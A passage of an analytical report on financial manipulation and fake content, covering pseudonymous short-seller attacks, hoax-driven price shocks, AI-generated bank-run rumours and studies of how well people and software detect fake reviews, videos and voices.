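Cryptocurrency traders can fake demand without persuading anyone. Robbins LLP reports that in April 2026 US prosecutors indicted ten people from four firms for wash trading, in which a trader secretly acts as both buyer and seller to make a token look popular. The FBI had created its own token to catch them. A wash trader still has to find a real buyer for the final sale.

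### Which cost held these schemes back

Text was a small expense even when people wrote all of it. The promotion firm in the SEC's complaint received at least $1 million in cash and shares for a little over 400 articles, or roughly $2,500 an article, from which it had to pay its writers. Twelve articles at that price come to $30,000, while Galena's insiders sold more than $16 million of stock.

Chat groups need far more writing because somebody has to keep the conversation going for weeks. To estimate the cost for the invented scheme with 2,000 followers, we assume that ten people run the chats full-time for eight weeks at $3 an hour, the wage from the earlier example. We also assume that one viewer in 10,000 joins and invests, and that adverts cost $10 per 1,000 views.

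| Item | Cost | Does AI change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the shares | $1,100,000, recovered on selling | No |
| Adverts | $200,000 | Only if AI persuades more viewers to invest |
| Running the chats | $9,600 | Yes, to almost nothing |

The scheme earns $1.4 million before these expenses and about $1.19 million after them. If the chats cost nothing, the profit would rise by less than 1%, and even at $15 an hour they would cost only $48,000. The attacker is limited mainly by the money needed to buy the shares and the cost of finding people who will follow instructions. If a tireless, fluent chatbot doubled the share of viewers who ended up investing, it would save $100,000 in adverts, ten times what it would save in wages. Fluency could matter a good deal, since the SEC alleges that some of the people behind the ten schemes lived in China and Hong Kong, while many of their targets were American.

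The promoters had trouble finding writers who would keep the payment for their articles secret. Emails in the SEC's complaint show them turning down one candidate after another who insisted on disclosing it. From 2012 the firm relied partly on ghost-writers and invented names. A language model would have solved that problem at once, but not the problem of readers' trust, because Kogan and colleagues found that articles by authors with more followers moved trading more.

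Generative AI might also have kept the scheme secret for longer. The SEC got its evidence because promoters had to approach real writers, including Pearson.

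## Event studies of false news and attacks by short sellers

The paid articles lifted small companies' shares over several months. False bad news usually works faster, and the attacker has to finish trading before somebody proves it false. Suppose an attacker borrows 10,000 shares, sells them at $50, and buys them back after a false report pushes the price down to $40. The attacker earns $100,000, less the cost of borrowing the shares. If the company denies the report before the attacker buys the shares back, and the price recovers to $49, the profit falls to $10,000 before that cost. The profit depends on the position taken before the report appears and on how long the correction takes.

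Attackers can also use options. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value when the share price falls. A call option is the right to buy at a fixed price, and it gains value when the share price rises.

Mitts gives the example of Insulet, which makes insulin pumps. On 29 November 2016 a writer using the pen name SkyTides published an article about the company on Seeking Alpha. Insulet's shares had closed at $35.21 the day before. By 1 December they had fallen about 7%, to $32.77, but on 5 December they rose above $35.21. Somebody had bought a large number of puts the day before the article and sold them soon after it. If a put giving the right to sell a share at $35 had cost $1 (an invented figure), it would have been worth at least $2.23 on 1 December, more than double what the buyer paid. Once the shares recovered, it would have been worth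 far less.

Nobody has shown who bought the puts. The article mostly reported other people's allegations, and Mitts found no obvious false statement of fact in it.

### How Mitts matched the articles

Mitts collected all 14,730 articles that Seeking Alpha published between 2010 and 2017 in its section for bets against companies. Dropping any article that came within a week of another about the same company left 9,121. Dropping articles about companies worth less than $2 billion left 4,785, because small companies' share prices often react too slowly for a test that covers only a few days. Three crowd workers looked up each author's profile, and Mitts generally counted an author as pseudonymous only if all three agreed that the profile didn't identify a real person.

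Pseudonymous writers attacked slightly smaller and less profitable companies than writers who used their real names. Comparing the two groups directly could therefore mix up the effect of the target's size or profitability with the effect of a pen name. Mitts paired each pseudonymous article with the real-name article that resembled it most in the company's size, finances, industry and trading patterns, and in the year and hour of publication. The average target was worth $51 billion in one group and $63 billion in the other before matching, and about $52 billion in both afterward. The matched sample has 2,900 articles, 1,720 of them pseudonymous.

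Mitts then estimated how each share would have moved without the article, using its behaviour in the preceding months and the movement of the wider market. On average, shares fell about 1% more than expected around both pseudonymous and real-name articles. The loss after pseudonymous articles shrank by 31%, from 1.06% two days after publication to 0.73% three days later, while the loss after real-name articles did not shrink.

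Mitts calls these reversals sharp, but a third of a 1% loss is small. The regression results imply that after a 10% fall, a company attacked under a real name typically lost another 1.3% over the next few days, while one attacked under a pen name gained about 0.5%. Much of the difference comes from the real-name targets, which kept falling.

The options data are stronger evidence that somebody planned the trades. Compared with the real-name attacks, outstanding calls fell by about 8% relative to puts on the day of a pseudonymous article, then rose by about 9% while the price was recovering. Exchanges report outstanding contracts a day late, so the fall reflects trading on the day before publication. Only the author, anyone the author had told and possibly Seeking Alpha's editors knew the article was coming. Mitts can't see who placed the trades, and the figures are averages, so the data don't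 show that any particular author cheated.

### Why investors listen to a new name

Mitts explains the pattern with a 1992 model by the economists Benabou and Laroque. Investors start with some belief b that a writer is honest. An honest writer's reports are right with probability q, and a dishonest writer's with a lower probability d. Investors therefore expect the next report to be right with probability

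π = bq + (1 − b)d

and if it turns out to be wrong, their belief falls to

b(1 − q)/(1 − π)

Take b = 50%, q = 80% and d = 50%, so the dishonest writer does no better than a coin toss. Then π is 65%. One wrong report lowers the believed probability that the writer is honest from 50% to 29%, and a second lowers it to 14%. If honest writers were always right, a single wrong report would lower it to zero. But a writer who adopts a new pen name starts again at 50%.

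Investors believe some pseudonymous articles because honest writers also have reasons to hide their names, such as an employer's rules or the cost of defending a lawsuit over a true report. Betting against the targets of pseudonymous articles was also profitable on average in Mitts's data, even after the price reversals.

If writers drop a name once it has lost its value, discredited pen names should disappear. About 19% of the real-name articles were their author's last, against about 23% of the pseudonymous ones. The share was about 95% for pseudonymous authors whose latest attack barely moved the price and whose earlier attacks had tended to cause price drops that later reversed. However, Mitts found a similar result for discredited authors who used their real names, and some pseudonymous authors may have disappeared because they gave up writing.

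Mitts compared writing styles to see whether the authors came back under new names. Pseudonymous articles were slightly closer in style to the work of authors who had already stopped publishing, but the overall difference was only marginally significant. The evidence is therefore good that discredited names disappear, but weaker that the same people return under new ones. The comparison also assumes that people write their own articles, which is less certain now.

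### What the $20.1 billion measures

For the 1,720 pseudonymous articles, Mitts added up all trading in each target's shares on the day of publication and the next four trading days, which came to about $4.9 trillion. If all those trades had taken place at the price on the fifth day after publication, the sellers would have received $20.1 billion more.

That is about 0.4% of the value traded, or $11.7 million per article. The money went from sellers to buyers, most of whom had presumably never heard of the article, so the figure is a poor measure of what attackers earned.

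Part of the $20.1 billion may have nothing to do with the attacks. The calculation uses actual prices, and American shares rose by roughly 0.04% per trading day over those eight years. The trades took place an average of three days before the comparison price, so on a rough estimate the market's ordinary rise would add about 0.13%, or $6 billion, which is nearly a third of the total.

Mitts argues that the real cost to society comes from a wider gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. Dealers widen the gap when they suspect that other traders know more than they do, which makes the share more expensive for everyone to trade. For each extra percentage point that the price fell, the gap widened by about 2% more after a pseudonymous attack than after one made under a real name.

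### Farmland Partners

On 11 July 2018, a report published on Seeking Alpha under the pen name Rota Fortunae accused Farmland Partners of inventing earnings. Delevingne (2021), in *I regret any harm short seller compensates target in rare move*, put the one-day fall in the share price at 39% and reported that the research had helped to reduce the company's value by as much as $115 million. Institutional Investor's *Stunning Confessions of a Short Seller* reports that the author, a small investor in Texas, later admitted to making false statements and to profiting from short-dated put options.

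In June 2021 the author settled the company's lawsuit. Farmland Partners (2021) announced that he had retracted the article and had to pay the company "a multiple" of his profits under the settlement. Delevingne called the settlement a rare development, and such payments will deter few attackers if they seldom happen.

The retraction came almost three years after the article, and the damage to the company went beyond its share price. In July 2018, shareholders brought a class action against Farmland Partners, based mainly on the article's allegations. A court dismissed the suit in April 2022, and the plaintiffs did not appeal, according to the company.

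Farmland also sued Sabrepoint, a Dallas hedge fund, accusing it of taking part in the scheme. Sabrepoint's law firm, Winstead (2021), said its client was not responsible for the article or its allegations. A Texas trial court threw the case out in December 2021, an appeals court revived it in 2023, and the state's supreme court agreed in 2025 that it could continue. According to Farmland Partners' annual report of February 2026, the appeals court had not yet settled a remaining question. No court has ruled on whether the fund did anything wrong.

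### Attacks that turn out to be true

Short sellers also expose real fraud. In January 2020 the short seller Muddy Waters published an anonymous report alleging that Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain, had invented much of its sales. The company denied the allegation, then disclosed in April that an internal investigation had found about $310 million of fabricated transactions. If investors had routinely ignored anonymous attacks, the fraud might have lasted longer.

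Price reversals can help distinguish true allegations from false ones, because the price should stay down if the allegations are true and recover if they are false. Mitts treats a reversal as necessary for manipulation but not as proof of it. Prices also reverse after honest mistakes and overreactions to true news.

The averages also don't show how many attacks were false. Five days after pseudonymous attacks, the average price fall had reversed by 31%. This could mean that 31% of the attacks were worthless and the rest entirely true, or that every attack exaggerated a real problem by about 45%, causing a 1.06% fall where 0.73% was justified. The first would call for action against a minority of writers, while the second would be ordinary salesmanship.

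Five days is also a short time to find out the truth. Luckin's investors waited two months for confirmation, and Farmland's waited almost three years for a retraction. In both cases, a test over a few days would have had to rely on what investors believed that week.

The attacker's own trades may be more informative. Mitts and the law professor John Coffee argue that somebody who bets on a fall and then, a day or two later, on a recovery can't have believed that the bad news justified the lower price. In February 2020 twelve law professors, including Mitts, asked the SEC to clarify that closing a short position soon after publishing a report, without having disclosed the plan to do so, can be fraud. But an honest short seller might also take a quick profit to limit the risk of a loss. Mitts and Coffee suggested that a sudden change of position should count as evidence, but not as conclusive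 evidence. Mitts discloses consulting work on such cases.

Courts also find such cases hard because, as Mitts notes, pseudonymous attacks often consist of murky opinions, and it is difficult to prove intent to deceive without knowing who the author is.

### Shocks that lasted minutes

The attacks in Mitts's sample unfolded over days, while four well-known false reports moved prices within minutes. The figures in the table are approximate.

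| Event | False report | Price change | Time to recover | What it took to stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, August 2000 | A press release said the chief executive had resigned and past profits were overstated | −60% in the company's shares | A few hours, including a trading halt | An email to a press release distributor |
| Associated Press, April 2013 | A tweet said explosions at the White House had injured President Obama | −1% in the S&P 500 index | Under ten minutes | Control of the news agency's Twitter account |
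| Pentagon image, May 2023 | An AI-generated picture showed an explosion near the Pentagon | −0.3% in the S&P 500 | Under an hour | A picture costing cents and accounts to post it |
| Tariff pause, April 2025 | A headline said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs | Several per cent up in the S&P 500 | Under an hour | Apparently nothing, since it seems to have been a garbled report of an interview |

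Only the Emulex hoaxer is known to have made money. He had worked for the distributor, Internet Wire, and knew how to make a release look as if it came from a client. He was facing a loss of nearly $100,000 on a bet against Emulex. After sending the release, he bought back the shares he owed while the price was low, then bought more and sold them after the recovery. His total profit was about $241,000.

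The other three moved far more money in total but would have been harder to exploit. A perfectly timed $1 million bet would have earned about $600,000 on Emulex, $10,000 on the Associated Press tweet and $3,000 on the Pentagon picture, before costs. An attacker could have multiplied the last two profits with borrowed money, but would have had only minutes to close the position.

The channel explains the differences between the four better than the quality of the writing does. The Associated Press tweet was a dozen words that anybody could have written, and it worked because it came from the agency's real account. The Emulex release was ordinary corporate prose, and news services repeated it because it arrived through a distributor they trusted. Large news organisations also repeated the tariff headline. The Pentagon picture had the most elaborate content but the smallest effect. Its channel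 was the weakest, mainly social media accounts with paid verification badges, one of which posed as a Bloomberg feed.

Four cases can't settle the question. An unconfirmed picture of smoke is less important to investors than a change in trade policy, and in April 2025 the market was already volatile. Emulex was a single company, so one piece of news could change its value far more than an index's. But Mitts's study points the same way. Words related to fraud were no more common in pseudonymous attacks than in real-name ones, and the words that best predicted a pseudonymous author looked like noise. Mitts concludes that provocative writing did not cause the reversals.

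In the attacker's calculation, a trusted channel is a very expensive account, and cheap text does little to reduce its cost. AI might still help an attacker gain access to one by making it easier to impersonate a company or one of its advisers.

In the clearest case of 2026, a London man admitted creating fake financial documents and identities, with guidance from ChatGPT, to promote a bogus £154 million takeover of the oil company Touchstone Exploration (Tech Times UK, *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover*, 2026). He owned nearly £70,000 of its shares and hoped to double their value, so this was a small case of promotion rather than an attack by a short seller.

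Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026), in *Narrative Integrity Risk*, argue that coordinated market manipulation with AI is "already well underway", but none of their examples is an AI-made false story that moved a share price. The posts by apparent depositors before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 expressed worry about a bank that really was in trouble. The other two examples were thefts, one through about 770 AI-generated Facebook adverts for cryptocurrency scams and one through a fake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup more than £20 million.

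### Trading halts

An exchange can stop trading in a share to give investors time to check a report. Nasdaq halted trading in Emulex about 15 minutes after the false press release began to spread. The company denied the story before trading resumed, and the price then recovered most of its loss. Prosecutors estimated that investors who sold before the halt lost nearly $110 million.

American exchanges now automatically pause trading in most large companies' shares for five minutes when the price would otherwise move more than about 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If each pause let the price fall by another 5%, a fall of 60% would take about 18 pauses, or an hour and a half. Emulex issued its denial in less time than that. A halt also stops an attacker from closing a position, and the next chance to trade may come after the denial.

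The automatic rules would not have stopped trading during the other market-wide shocks. Trading in all American shares stops only when the S&P 500 has fallen 7% from the previous day's close, far more than it fell in 2013 or 2023, and there is no equivalent rule for sudden rises like the one in April 2025.

Halts also help only if somebody can refute the report quickly. A chief executive can deny within minutes that he has resigned, but answering an allegation about a company's accounts may take an audit, so a five-minute pause would not have protected Farmland. The typical attack in Mitts's sample moved the price by about 1% over several days, which is too slow to trigger a pause.

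### The British survey on bank rumours

False news could do more damage at a bank than at most companies, because a bank can't repay all its depositors at once. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours. In February 2025 the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a British study of what AI-made rumours might do. They used AI to produce false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money wasn't safe, then showed samples to members of the public.

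Tech Monitor reports that 60.8% of the 500 people polled said they were extremely (33.6%) or somewhat (27.2%) likely to move their money. About 80% said they were likely to share the content, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025). The study's best-known claim is that £10 spent on social media adverts could move as much as £1 million of deposits. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports that the researchers calculated this from average deposits, advert prices and estimates of how many people would see the adverts.

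The published figures are enough to reconstruct most of the calculation. The study projected that 1,000 adverts would lead 405 people to move their money. That number fits if the adverts reach 667 people, who see an average of 1.5 each, and 60.8% of them move their money. At an average balance of £8,267, the 405 people would move £3.3 million. The study raised the total to £10.7 million to allow for sharing. For £10 of advertising to move £1 million, 1,000 adverts would have to cost about £33 without sharing or £107 with it.

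The estimate assumes that everyone who said "somewhat likely" would act, and would move an entire average balance. It also assumes that everyone an advert reaches reads it as carefully as a survey respondent. The table changes only these assumptions about behaviour. A dagger (†) marks an invented number.

| Step | Study's assumptions | More cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| People reached by 1,000 adverts | 667 | 667 |
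| Share who take in the message | 100% | 5%† |
| Share who say they are likely to move money | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Share of those who then do it | 100% | 10%† |
| People who move money | 405 | 2 |
| Money moved at £8,267 each | £3.3 million | £17,000 |

The result falls to a two-hundredth of the original, so £10 moves about £5,000. The cautious numbers are guesses, as nobody has measured the true ones, and these guesses affect the result much more than the survey's sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The people polled also had no money at stake. In real life a worried customer might first check the news, ring the bank, or remember that the British guarantee scheme then covered deposits up to £85,000, about ten times the average balance. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the American limit, so its customers had a much stronger reason to withdraw their money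 quickly.

The reported figures also don't include a comparison with people who saw a rumour written by a person, or no rumour at all. Some of the 60.8% might have said the same after reading any alarming story about their bank, so the survey can't show what AI added. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classes the study as a hazard because no run had taken place.

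The multiplication could also underestimate withdrawals. In a real run, each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a reason to leave, so a small start can grow very quickly, and the survey cannot capture that. Moving £100 million out of a bank would cost £1,000 in adverts on the study's assumptions and about £200,000 on the cautious ones. The £200,000 campaign would need around six million advert views, which gives the bank and the social media platform more time to notice. An attacker would earn nothing from the withdrawals and would have to profit by betting against the bank's shares, but the survey did not cover how investors would react.

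## Experiments on whether people and software can spot fakes

The British survey asked people what they would do after reading a rumour about their bank, but not whether they could tell it was false. Other experiments have tested how well people spot fake product reviews, video clips and recorded voices, and several also tested software on the same task.

### Three studies of AI-written reviews

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, by a team mostly based at the University of Nottingham, used 25 genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by the language model ChatGPT o1. In the first study, 288 British adults, chosen to match the national population in age, sex and ethnicity, read all 50 and labelled each as human-written or AI-generated.

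Participants correctly judged whether reviews were genuine or AI-written 50.8% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. They flagged 35.8% of the AI-written reviews as fake, but also 34.2% of the genuine ones. On average, they rated their confidence at 67 out of 100. People who knew language models well did no better than people who had never used one, and younger readers did only slightly better than older ones.

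In the second study, seven leading language models classified the same 50 reviews three times each. None was more than about 50% accurate. Most called nearly every review genuine, and on average they caught 9% of the fakes. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, identified them as fake in one of 75 attempts. These were general-purpose models from early 2025 given a simple instruction, so newer or specially trained ones may do better.

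The third study looked for features that made a review hard to judge. For people, the star rating mattered most. The higher the rating, the more often they called a review fake, whether or not it was. The correlation between a review's rating and the share of readers who judged it correctly was 0.75 for fakes and −0.72 for genuine reviews. Readers were therefore sceptical of praise and easily fooled by invented complaints.

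This bias helps saboteurs, who already need far fewer fakes to lower an average than promoters need to raise one. It matters most where shoppers read the text or where a platform relies on users to report suspicious reviews, because a star average counts every review whether or not readers believe it. Users would report some fake and some genuine praise, and leave many fake complaints alone. However, the victim of a fake complaint can check it against sales records and has good reason to dispute it.

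The finding about complaints comes from very few reviews. The fakes averaged 3.92 stars and the genuine reviews 4.4, so at most nine of the fakes and five of the genuine ones could have had one or two stars. One model wrote all the fakes, which covered a single product category. The broader result is less surprising, since readers and editors also struggled to spot the paid stock articles written by people.

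### A million reviews, 5% of them fake

A platform judges millions of reviews, most of them genuine, so even a detector with a low error rate removes many genuine ones. Suppose a site receives a million reviews and 5% are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine reviews removes 45,000 fakes and 19,000 genuine reviews, so about three in ten removals are mistakes.

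If q is the share of reviews that are fake, c the share of fakes the detector catches and f the share of genuine reviews it wrongly flags, then

genuine share of removals = f(1 − q) / (cq + f(1 − q))

The table shows what happens as the detector gets worse. The last column uses the earlier estimate that an unverified post costs 27 cents with AI text.

| Detector | Fakes removed | Genuine reviews removed | Genuine share of removals | Attacker's cost per surviving fake |
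|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30% | $2.70 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 5% | 35,000 | 47,500 | 58% | $0.90 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 10% | 25,000 | 95,000 | 79% | $0.54 |
| Readers in the Nottingham study | 17,900 | 324,900 | 95% | $0.42 |

If the site removed everything that readers like those in the Nottingham study flagged, it would lose a third of its reviews, and 4.9% of the rest would still be fake.

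The results depend as much on the share of reviews that are fake as on the detector. If 15% of the million reviews were fake, the first detector would remove 135,000 fakes and 17,000 genuine reviews, so only 11% of its removals would be mistakes. The site would still be worse off, because 15,000 fakes would remain instead of 5,000.

A platform can also make the same detector stricter, which catches more fakes but flags more genuine reviews. Researchers therefore often report AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on how strict the setting is. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100%. If the scores of fakes and genuine items follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUC of about 99% to catch 90% of fakes while flagging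 only 2% of genuine items.

### Detectors that read the wording

Software that reads only the text has trouble reaching 99% on material unlike its training data. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) tested nine such detectors on 7,500 human-written documents and 12,500 AI-written ones. The documents covered five kinds of text, including Yelp reviews, and the AI-written ones came from five models. Each test used a model and a kind of text that were absent from the detector's training data. Across all 25 combinations, the paper's new method had an average AUC of 88.8%, and the eight older ones ranged from 56% to 84%.

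Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUC of 88.8% that flags 2% of genuine reviews catches about 37% of fakes. In the million-review example, it would remove about 18,500 fakes and 19,000 genuine reviews. To catch 90% of the fakes, it would have to flag a third of the genuine reviews.

Detectors of AI-written text can do worse on a new kind of text than on text from a new model. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers to questions and tested them on text from five other models. One detector scored between 97.6% and 99.3% when the kind of text stayed the same. On a different collection of texts, another scored between 50% and 61%, while the most robust stayed above 90%. A review site may be able to avoid much of this problem by training a detector on its own reviews.

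Detection also depends on how the AI text was produced. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a test on literary prose in which leading detectors flagged 97% of the AI text produced one way and 3% of that produced another way. Lerman and colleagues warn that AI-written text can escape older methods for catching fake reviews, which looked for psychological signs that a person was lying.

A few fake reviews that get past a text filter can do a lot of damage if they all make the same point. In *Safeguarding Marketing Research*, Mukherjee (2024) used AI to rewrite genuine reviews so that they made false claims, for example about prices. Standard filters let many of them through. Genuine reviews seldom mention price, so a small number of false price claims badly distorted the results of software that companies use to track customers' opinions. If 20 of 1,000 genuine reviews complain about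 price (an invented figure), ten fake complaints make up only about 1% of all reviews but increase price complaints by half.

Even a perfect detector of AI writing would be poor at spotting fakes. If 3% of the honest reviewers in the million-review example asked a chatbot to tidy their wording, the detector would flag 28,500 genuine reviews. It would also miss every fake that a person wrote.

### Accounts and the links between them

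Platforms can also look at an account's behavior, such as when and how often it posts, and at its links to other accounts, devices and products. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* found that Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews formed tight clusters, because the sellers relied on the same reviewers. The paper also applied its method to Amazon's whole home and kitchen category, with 65,000 products and 11 million reviews. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the method flagged about 1,500 products, or 2.3%, whose sellers had likely bought fake reviews.

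*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* used only public data and identified 92.2% of the reviewers its researchers had independently seen being recruited. Of the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked as most suspicious, 87 were for products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook recruitment groups. The 92.2% is hard to interpret without a false positive rate, since a method that flagged everyone would score 100%. The 87 out of 100 is better evidence that the method works, but only on the most obvious cases.

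The same method suggests that about one in eight verified-purchase five-star reviews in a 2023 Amazon dataset were part of a structure that looked like coordinated recruitment. Some of those reviews may be genuine.

*JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures from a working system, a detector at the Chinese retailer JD.com that uses both the wording of reviews and the connections between them. For each review, it finds the 25 most similar recent ones, looks up the accounts, devices, internet addresses and products connected to them, and collects other reviews from those sources. A language model then reads the evidence, decides whether the review is fake and explains why.

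The team compared it with other methods on JD.com's data. In the table, precision is the share of flagged reviews that were fake, and recall is the share of fake reviews that each method caught.

| Method | Main signal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for AI-written restaurant reviews | Wording | 91.6% | 64.8% |
| Network method developed for Amazon | Links | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| JD.com's previous system | Both | 95.3% | 83.0% |
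| New system | Both | 98.8% | 90.1% |

The wording detector missed about a third of the fakes. The network method caught more, but a larger share of its flags were wrong. Removing the evidence on accounts, devices, addresses and products hurt the new system's performance more than removing the similar reviews. In live use, the new system found 27% more fakes than the previous one and cut the time staff spent checking each case by 75%.

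Precision also depends on how many of the test reviews are fake, which Lu and colleagues don't report. They also don't explain how they established which reviews were fake. If half the test reviews were fake, the system wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the genuine ones. On a site where 5% of reviews are fake, the same error rate would lower its precision from 98.8% to about 81%.

Combining signals also helps detect AI-run accounts. In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tested software on simulated attacks in which fake profiles tried to skew a site's recommendations. Their software used links, timing and text together, and its average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 87.0%. On profiles run by AI agents, it beat the best text-only method by 10.9 points.

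Generative AI weakens the wording signal most, since anyone can now produce fluent and varied text. It partly weakens the behaviour signal, because it can fill an account's history with plausible posts, though it can't make the account older or give it real purchases. It leaves the links largely intact, because attackers reuse accounts to spread the cost of getting them. The links should therefore last for as long as accounts cost money, and a fall in account prices would threaten this kind of detection more than a better language model would.

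### Provenance records

Images, sound and video can carry a record of where they came from. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, explains the leading standard, C2PA. A camera, editing program or AI generator records in the file how it made or changed the content, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. If anybody alters the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

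Invisible watermarks and fingerprints can support signed records. A watermark hides information in a picture or sound by making tiny changes to it. A fingerprint is a compact summary of a known file that investigators can compare with new files. Young and colleagues recommend combining signed records with watermarks, and see fingerprints mainly as a tool for manual investigations.

A valid record shows who signed a file, but the signer may be lying. Young and colleagues make this point even though Microsoft helped found the group behind C2PA. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) is more critical. It notes that the standard guarantees only that software can detect changes to the record and to certain parts of the file, and argues that some of the standard's supporters have claimed more than that.

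A missing record is even weaker evidence that a picture is fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the records are voluntary and that most ways of uploading a picture remove them. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 news pictures are fake, no fake has a valid record and 10% of the genuine pictures do. That leaves 910 pictures without a record, and 11% of those are fake, compared with 10% of all the pictures. If 90% of the genuine pictures had a record, 53% of all the pictures without one would be fake. Records therefore become much more useful once most honest publishers attach them.

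Platforms don't always show users the records that exist. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content.

| Platform | Share labelled as AI, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

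All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit of 516 posts in October 2025. Part of the problem is that companies use different markers. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they weren't checking for the type of tag Meta used.

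The audit used mainstream generators and did not try to hide anything, so its results probably reflect the platforms' best performance. The EU, India, China and New York now require AI labels on some adverts by law (Rijo 2026, *AI disclosure label*), though fraudsters have little reason to comply. X is testing automatic detection and tagging of AI-made posts (Hutchinson 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

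Signed records and watermarks do little for product reviews. Signed records work for text only inside certain documents, such as PDF files, and text watermarks perform worse on short passages. The closest thing a review has to a signed record is the verified-purchase label. The Nottingham team concludes that review systems without trustworthy purchase checks are now open to automated fraud, but the paid reviews on Amazon would have passed a purchase check.

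### Synthetic video and voice

A fake announcement by a chief executive could move a share price if investors believed it. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (*DF26*, 2026) tested whether people could spot fake videos of this general kind. They collected 271 real videos of one person speaking in public and used seven recent generators to make 2,420 synthetic ones. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound.

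The volunteers caught 52.6% of the synthetic clips, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% for two collections of older fakes. They called only 24% of real clips fake, so they were more than twice as likely to flag a synthetic clip as a real one. Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% result barely above chance, which understates how well the volunteers did. But the volunteers flagged only 25% of clips from the generator that fooled them most, about the same as for real footage.

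Other recent studies found higher scores. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people caught 72% of fake videos and were just as confident about fakes as about real ones. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people caught 73%, with a large gap between easy and difficult fakes. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested 80 people in person on clips with sound. Hearing participants were right 88.0% of the time. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants scored lower, at 76.4%, mainly because they rejected more of the real clips. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine earlier studies and found that untrained people often do little better than guess on still pictures of faces. Scores vary widely between studies, depending on which fakes the researchers chose and whether there was sound.

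In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged 35,532 voice clips as real or fake, with the fakes drawn from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. Fakes from commercial systems were the hardest to spot, and players caught 61.3% of them. But players recognised only 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7% in 2021.

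Müller and Choong interpret the fall as growing distrust of real speech. This is plausible, but the two games used different real recordings and attracted different players, which may explain part of the fall. Accuracy also varied with listening conditions in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), where people judged voice clones correctly 68% of the time when only listening, 66% when also doing another task and 75% when a video played alongside.

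The next table applies the results to a stream of items in which 5% are fake.

| What people judged | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Share of flagged items that would be fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews (*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*) | 35.8% | 34.2% | 5% |
| Short silent videos (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 10% |
| Deepfake videos (*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*) | 72% | 21% | 15% |
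| Voices (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 35.9% | 9% |

In every row, most of the items that people flagged would be genuine. If a company's chief executive posts a real video to deny a false story, and investors are as suspicious as these participants, a fifth to a third of them may think the video is fake too. Fewer would doubt a denial made through an official channel, because they could check where it came from.

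Software does well on fakes like those in its training data, but worse on new ones. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on an older collection of videos. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 76% to 94% on another collection of mostly older fakes. On new videos they ranged from 44% to 70%, and several detectors did no better than guessing (an AUC of 50%).

Retraining can recover much of the loss. After the team retrained the best detector on clips from one open-source generator, the detector scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators and stayed at 70% on the fourth. Its training data included no clips from any of the four. Retraining on clips from two other generators left its average score roughly unchanged or lowered it, so the gain depended on which generator supplied the training clips.

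Voice detection looks better. Müller and Choong's own software was right 94.5% of the time, but only about 84% on two newer families of speech systems. Its training data included private material, so it is unclear how many of the 138 systems were new to it. Even with 94.5% accuracy, the software could flag more real recordings than fake ones when fakes are rare. If a million recordings included 50,000 fakes, and the software made mistakes equally often on real and fake clips, it would catch 47,250 fakes and wrongly flag 52,250 real recordings.

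Software and people also detect different things. People couldn't tell one generator's clips from real footage, but for several detectors it was one of the easier generators to catch. A company checking a suspicious recording would therefore do better to use both.

### What laboratory readers cannot see

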